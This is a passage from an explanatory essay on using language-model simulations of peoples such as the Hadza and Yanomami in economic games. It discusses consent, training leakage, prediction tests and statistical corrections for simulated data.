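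Encyclopedias also describe peoples without asking them, and few would call that unethical in itself. But a simulation speaks as a member of the people, which can make an outsider's summary sound like testimony. Wang and colleagues compare this to disability research that uses blindfolded sighted people in place of blind people. The sighted participants do not move through the world as blind people do, and their results can crowd out what blind people would have said.

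These objections are strongest when the simulated result is the only published finding about a people, and weakest when a researcher uses the agent only to test instructions and attributes nothing to the people it is supposed to represent. Agnew and colleagues also point out that some communities may prefer to leave the work to a model, and that researchers should ask them. Asking them is a reasonable test of the ethical argument, because the argument is meant to protect those communities.

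### Songs, stories and consent

To make the profiles more authentic, González Bonorino and colleagues suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected, or gathering new "non-choice data" (anything other than decisions in experiments, such as interviews) from the peoples themselves. This would keep the game results out of the profile, so researchers could still use them to test the agent.

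Such material would bring a profile closer to how people describe themselves, but ethnographers still decide what to record and how to translate it. What people say can also differ from what they do. Hadza stories, for example, might praise sharing as warmly as magazine articles do. An interviewer would learn more about how Hadza people might play the dictator game by asking what happens when someone hides honey, or whether the rules for sharing meat also apply to wages.

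The right to use the material is a separate question. A person who sang for an anthropologist in 1970 did not agree to let a company's language model answer in their people's name. The handling of Yanomami blood samples shows the harm that using material without such agreement can cause. American researchers collected the blood in the 1960s, and laboratories kept it for decades, although Yanomami funeral customs require that nothing of the dead remain. In 2015, American institutions returned many of the samples to Brazil for burial.

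Individual consent may also not be enough, because a profile makes claims about everyone in the group. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this problem. Applied to a cultural profile, they would mean that the community should benefit from the project and have a say in whether researchers build the agent, what goes into the profile and who may use it.

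Researchers could read the finished profile aloud in the local language and let members of the culture correct it before the agent plays any games. They will not always agree, and a village leader may prefer a more flattering version than others would give. Recording these disagreements would be better than forcing a single version, and could produce several profiles instead of one.

People also need to be able to withdraw their material, which is easier with retrieval-augmented generation than with fine-tuning. If a family no longer wants researchers to use a story, the researchers can delete it from the collection and write a new profile. It is much harder to remove the story's influence from a model that a company has trained on it. Researchers who send a profile to a commercial model should therefore find out whether the company keeps the text or trains on it, and tell the community before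 anyone consents.

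## What each use requires: piloting, predicting and replacing human subjects

Researchers can put a synthetic cultural agent to four uses, and each requires different evidence.

| Use | What the simulation has to do |
|---|---|
| Checking instructions | Stumble over wording that would also confuse people |
| Generating hypotheses | Suggest ideas that prove true more often than the ideas researchers would otherwise test |
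| Predicting an unknown result | Come close to results that its training text did not contain |
| Replacing human subjects | Give the same estimates as people would, or have an error that researchers can measure and remove |

González Bonorino and colleagues propose the first three uses and reject the fourth.

### Checking instructions

Checking instructions is the least demanding use of a model, because nobody treats the answers as evidence about a people. In the dictator game, the six agents almost always answered "No", which would have given a field team reason to suspect that the question about giving "at most" a certain sum was unclear. Rewording a question takes minutes at a desk, but a team that discovers the fault in a remote village could lose the whole trip.

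A simulation that runs smoothly is weak evidence that the instructions are clear. The model was probably trained on many descriptions of the ultimatum game and can follow instructions that would confuse a first-time player. Players like Henrich's in Camisea also hear the rules aloud and in translation, whereas the model receives them as text. To find out how much a simulated pilot misses, researchers could give a model a mix of old instructions known to have confused players and corrected versions, then count how many of the faults the simulation exposes.

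### Training leakage

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) divides economic research with language models into two kinds. In a prediction problem, the researcher wants to know how well a model forecasts something, such as whether a bill will pass. In an estimation problem, the researcher uses the model's output in place of measurements to estimate a quantity, such as a people's average offer.

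A test of prediction is valid only if there is no training leakage, which means that the model must not have seen the test results in its training text. Suppose a share s of the results in a test were in that text. Then

measured accuracy = s × accuracy on seen results + (1 − s) × accuracy on new results

Suppose a model correctly predicts 90 percent of the results that were in its training text and 55 percent of new ones. If 80 percent of the test results were in its training text, it scores 83 percent overall. A researcher who relied on that score to plan a new experiment would expect 83 percent accuracy when the model's accuracy on new results is only 55 percent.

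Ludwig and colleagues tested GPT-4o for leakage using the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. Its 91 percent accuracy in saying whether a bill had passed the House of Representatives is weak evidence of leakage, because answering "failed" every time would have been right for 93 percent of the bills. The clearer evidence is that, when shown only the first half of each description, the model completed 344 of them word for word. It still completed 330 when told to ignore everything after the date of the bill. Telling a model to disregard published experiments would therefore probably not make a test on the Hadza fair.

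Researchers can avoid leakage by testing a model on unpublished results or on results published after its training ended. They can also test it on a random sample from a known collection, such as all published ultimatum games. The model's score then shows how well it would do on the rest of the collection, but not on a new experiment.

### Leakage and the six peoples

The field results for the Hadza, the Machiguenga and the other peoples with data were published about two decades ago, some of them in widely cited papers. GPT-3.5 could have learned them from those papers or from the many later texts that summarise them. González Bonorino and colleagues made this more likely by mostly choosing peoples with published results, which they needed to compare the agents with field data. The Yanomami agent avoids this problem, but there are no field results to compare it with.

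González Bonorino and colleagues concede that their work does not meet the standard set by Ludwig and colleagues. But they argue that even "regurgitation" is an important finding if it makes the agent more representative, because researchers can then experiment with a better agent.

The reply has some force when researchers use agents to check instructions. An agent that answers roughly as the Hadza do is equally useful in a pilot whether it worked out those answers or memorised them. The reply is weak for prediction. An agent that has memorised the Machiguenga's average offer of 26 percent can repeat it in the same game, but researchers already have that number. They need predictions for games the Machiguenga haven't played, where a memorised average may not help.

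The six agents also failed to reproduce most of the known results, including the size of the offers and the rarity of refusals. Leakage usually makes a model look more accurate than it is, so it doesn't explain these mismatches. But it does make the few matches, such as the Hadza agent's frequent refusals, weaker evidence of accurate simulation.

Horton and colleagues show one way to check for memorised answers. In their experiment on the price of snow shovels, they translated the question into ten languages, had GPT-4 write ten variants about other goods, such as bread before a holiday, and asked it for ten more versions designed to draw different answers. They report that the effects of political persona and price persisted across these changes. This makes it unlikely that the model was reproducing one text, although it could still have learned the general finding from what others wrote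 about it.

A better test for the Hadza agent is already possible. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and the game in which Hadza players could give or take tokens appeared in 2025. A researcher could run the old model on the new game, using a profile built only from earlier sources. If the agent, like the Hadza players, took tokens when it had fewer and gave few away when it had more, it would have predicted a result that could not have been in its training data.

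### Experiments that models have predicted

Models have passed tests of this kind outside small-scale societies. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Across 476 treatment effects, the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85.

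The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and nearly 120,000 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage does not explain the success. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

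GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, however. Horton and colleagues suggest using simulated data for power calculations, which show how many people an experiment needs, and these calculations are sensitive to such errors. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

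n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. If a simulation suggests a d of 0.4, the researcher recruits 98 people per group. If the true value is 0.2, the study needs 392, and with 98 its chance of detecting the difference is only about 29 percent. In a small society, there may be no more people to recruit.

The choice of model matters a great deal. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts. The correlation was only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the model used to simulate the six peoples. The poor match between those simulations and the field data may therefore be partly due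 to the old model, and researchers should rerun the games with a current one before giving up on cultural profiles.

Language models' success at predicting experimental results in the United States may not extend to other places. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) covers experiments in which economists studied people in real settings such as workplaces and schools. According to *The AI interviewer*, the predictions were about 78 percent accurate across 276 experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that accuracy was lower for studies in non-Western contexts.

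### Choosing between two lives

Perhaps the best case for simulation comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a study in which Americans read pairs of short life stories and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. A sample story, published to illustrate the format but not used in the study, describes a folk musician who tours with her brothers, never marries, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

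GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, chose between the same pairs. Its system prompt described it only as an adult American. The human results were still unpublished, so they could not have been in its training data.

GPT-5.4's choices predicted a random American's choices better than another American's did. Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The model's choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, so the two agreed about two-thirds of the time.

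This does not mean that the model understands people better than they understand themselves. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the first life and 20 percent the second. Two people picked at random then agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while anyone who always names the majority's choice agrees with 80 percent of people. People were also much less consistent than the model, making the same choice four weeks later only about three-quarters of the time. After accounting for both the disagreement between people and their inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life that most people preferred in 86 percent of pairs without reasoning and 92 percent with it.

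They also calculated how much income people and the model would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work. When the model answered immediately, its valuations were within 50 percent of the human ones. When it reasoned first, its valuations were off by 50 to 150 percent, although its choices were more accurate. A researcher who picked the setting that best predicted choices would have got worse estimates of what people value.

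### Peoples with little written record

Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that the method could reach communities without internet access, because these communities may still appear in the text models are trained on. They leave open whether a prompt can bring out the preferences of a particular group.

Horton and colleagues describe how a model can learn about people's behavior both from social science and from everything else people write, such as reviews, complaints and advice. Americans have produced an enormous amount of the second kind of text. For the Yanomami or the Hadza, a model has to rely mostly on scholarship and other outsiders' accounts. These may describe in great detail how people share meat but contain few examples of someone deciding what to do with a day's wages.

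Another result of the life-choices study is discouraging for cultural profiles. GPT-5.4's answers did not become meaningfully more accurate when the researchers told it a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, or when they added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as attitudes to risk and money. The model did well by giving a typical American answer, whereas a synthetic cultural agent's prompt has to move it away from that answer. Differences between peoples may be easier to convey than differences between individuals, but the researchers did not test this.

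Some preferences may be so common that a model can predict them without a written record of the culture. If nearly everyone prefers a longer life with less hardship, a model trained on American text will predict many Tsimané choices correctly. To test whether a Tsimané agent captures anything more specific, researchers could give Tsimané and American participants the same pairs of stories, adapted so that both can follow them. They could then check whether the agent predicts a Tsimané person's choice better than the typical American choice does. If it does no better, its predictions have contributed nothing specific to the Tsimané.

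### A prediction registered before fieldwork

González Bonorino and colleagues describe the study that would properly test their method. Researchers would write a profile of a people who have never taken part in such experiments, record how the agent plays, and only then run the games in the field.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, did something similar with games instead of peoples. They started with a game in which two players each request an amount of money between 11 and 20, and a player earns a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. The best request depends on how far ahead a player expects the other to think. They gave GPT-4o prompts describing different depths of reasoning, then found the mixture of prompts that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human answers.

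Months later, they generated 883,320 new games by varying features such as the range of choices and the size of the bonus. They drew 1,500 at random, registered their plan, and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, their agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as GPT-4o did without special prompts. The agents also did better than two standard theories, by factors of 1.38 and 1.48. Because the games were a random sample, the average result applies to the full set of 883,320.

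They also tried prompts with no basis in theory, such as personality types and historical figures. Some matched the human answers in one version of the game but failed in others. The same could happen to a cultural profile that researchers revise until the agent reproduces the known Hadza offers.

A study of peoples could follow the same plan. Before anyone travels, the researchers would fix the profile, the prompt and the model, preferably one with published weights, since companies can change a commercial model without notice. They would register a probability for every possible offer and refusal, because a forecast that a people will "refuse often" is too vague to be proved wrong. The fieldworkers should not see the forecasts until they have finished, so that they cannot steer players towards the predicted choices. The people would also have to agree to take part in both halves of the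 study.

The agent's predictions also need to be compared with predictions from other sources. One could be the same model given only the people's name. Another could be the equation fitted to the fifteen small-scale societies, which needs only two scores for a people's way of life. Anthropologists who have lived with the people could make forecasts too. There is little reason to build the agent if it predicts no better than the equation.

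Testing the agent on one people would not be enough, because if it and a rival were equally good, the agent would still come closer half the time. With five peoples, it would have to come closer on all five before chance became an unlikely explanation (1 in 32, or about 3 percent). With ten, it would have to come closer on at least nine. That many expeditions would be expensive, but a team that already plans to run games in several societies could add the forecasts at almost no cost. The Yanomami agent's published answers could serve as the first forecast.

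### What a wrong hypothesis costs

Generating hypotheses seems to require very little, since fieldwork will show whether a hypothesis is true. Horton and colleagues defend simulation on similar grounds.

In one example, 43 models each played an employer choosing between two applicants for a dishwashing job, one with a year's experience and one with none. A minimum wage of $15 an hour made the models hire the experienced applicant more often, as employers had done in a field experiment by Horton. The effect was about three times as large when the prompt mentioned that dishwashers usually ask for $12. An economist could then test whether real employers also react more strongly to a minimum wage when they know the usual wage.

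Such a test is fairly cheap in an online labour market, but fieldwork in a remote society is not. The average cost of finding one true hypothesis is

cost per true hypothesis = cost of one test / share of hypotheses that are true

Suppose a field study costs $60,000. If one in three of an anthropologist's hypotheses is true, finding each true one costs $180,000 on average, compared with $600,000 if only one in ten of the model's is true. The model's hypotheses are free to produce, but that saves little because most of the expense is in testing. The model is worth using only if it raises the share of true hypotheses among those tested in the field, or produces good ones that nobody would have considered.

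Ludwig and colleagues therefore treat hypothesis generation as another prediction problem, in which leakage can again mislead researchers. Economists have long used the distance from a person's home to the nearest college to study how education affects earnings, so a model that proposes this method may only be repeating a well-known idea. Similarly, a model that suggests that market integration makes people more generous to strangers may be repeating what Henrich and colleagues concluded in 2001. To judge whether a model can generate good new ideas, a researcher would need to examine its suggestions on questions nobody has written about.

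Cultural hypotheses may also be harder than average for models. Many such hypotheses predict an interaction, meaning that a change in the game affects one culture more than another. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions when Cui and colleagues used it to repeat 154 psychology experiments.

A false hypothesis can still be worth testing if it comes from a theory. For example, very low offers from a people with busy markets would count against the market account for every society. Testing a hypothesis from a simulation can teach researchers less. If the Yanomami accept low offers, the result will count against only one GPT-3.5 agent, and researchers won't know whether the profile, the model or the wording caused the error. They can reduce this risk by first repeating the simulation with another model and a reworded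 prompt, then asking someone who knows the people whether the hypotheses that still hold make sense.

### Replacing human subjects

Replacement is the most demanding use, because the simulated answers become the result. Recent studies show that a simulation can look right and still give wrong results. Li and Ji compared three models with ordinary regressions fitted to human data from a climate experiment in 62 countries. The models' errors were only 7 percent larger than the regressions' for individual answers, but about twice as large for treatment effects (roughly nine points on a 100-point scale, compared with four).

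The models also overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with what they did about it. The correlation was 0.39 for simulated participants, and 0.75 when the prompt had the model reason from people's values to their actions. A synthetic agent that makes a generous offer because its persona "values sharing" may overstate the link between values and actions in the same way.

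Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to repeat a human experiment in which hundreds of players in a network chose, round after round, whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The closest of nine models reproduced the general course of cooperation, which fell early and then levelled off. But the simulated players were too alike. In one network, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.17 among people and 0.07 in the simulation. The simulated players also responded differently to their neighbours' choices than people did. The researchers needed the human data to choose among the nine models.

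Ludwig and colleagues propose using simulated answers together with a small human sample, which shows how far off the model is. For an average, the correction is

corrected average = M − (m − h)

Here M is the average simulated offer of the people who do not play, m is the average simulated offer of those who do, and h is their average real offer. The part in brackets is the model's error.

Suppose researchers have basic records on 1,040 adults from one culture. They choose 40 at random to play the ultimatum game for $10 and have a model simulate all 1,040, each with a separate persona. The 40 players offer an average of $3.40 in the real games and $5.50 in the simulation, so their simulated offers are $2.10 too high. The other 1,000 adults offer an average of $5.60 in the simulation, and subtracting $2.10 gives a corrected average of $3.50. This is slightly above the $3.40 from the real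 games because the model predicts slightly lower offers from the 40 players than from the rest.

The simulation improves the estimate only if it predicts individuals' offers well enough. If real offers have a standard deviation of $2.00, the average of 40 has a standard error of $0.32. If simulated offers have a standard deviation of $1.00 and a correlation of about 0.7 with the real ones, the corrected average has a standard error of $0.24, about the same as the average of 70 real offers. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is $0.33, slightly worse than using the 40 real offers alone. In studies so far, personas have predicted individuals only weakly.

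A single cultural profile can't improve the estimate. Every simulated offer comes from the same prompt, so M and m are equal apart from chance, and the formula reduces to h, the average of the 40 real offers. To benefit from a single profile, researchers would have to vary the game instead. They could simulate 200 versions with different stakes and rules, have people play a random 20, and use the simulation's errors on those 20 to correct the simulated average over all 200.

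Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on 5,000 congressional bills at a time, using human labels for only 250 of them. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Correcting with human labels also made the estimates depend less on the choice of model and prompt. In a similar exercise with financial news and no correction, changing the model or the prompt could reverse the sign of a result. But models are good at sorting bills by topic, so these results are not a reason to expect the same gain from simulated ultimatum offers.

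van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, also regard outright replacement as unreliable and work out when corrections of this kind make an experiment more precise. They provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and simulated ones.

Ludwig and colleagues end their paper with a checklist that economists can use as a working standard. Researchers making predictions should state which cases the predictions are meant to cover, how they chose the test cases, and how those test cases relate to the model's training text. Researchers making estimates should collect human data on a random sample.

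Those data have to come from the people being simulated, because the error can differ greatly between peoples. Under the strategy method, the Hadza agent refused $1 about 10 percentage points too often. The same correction would lower the Tsimané agent's refusal rate from 86 to 76 percent, but almost all the Tsimané whom Gurven asked accepted such an offer.
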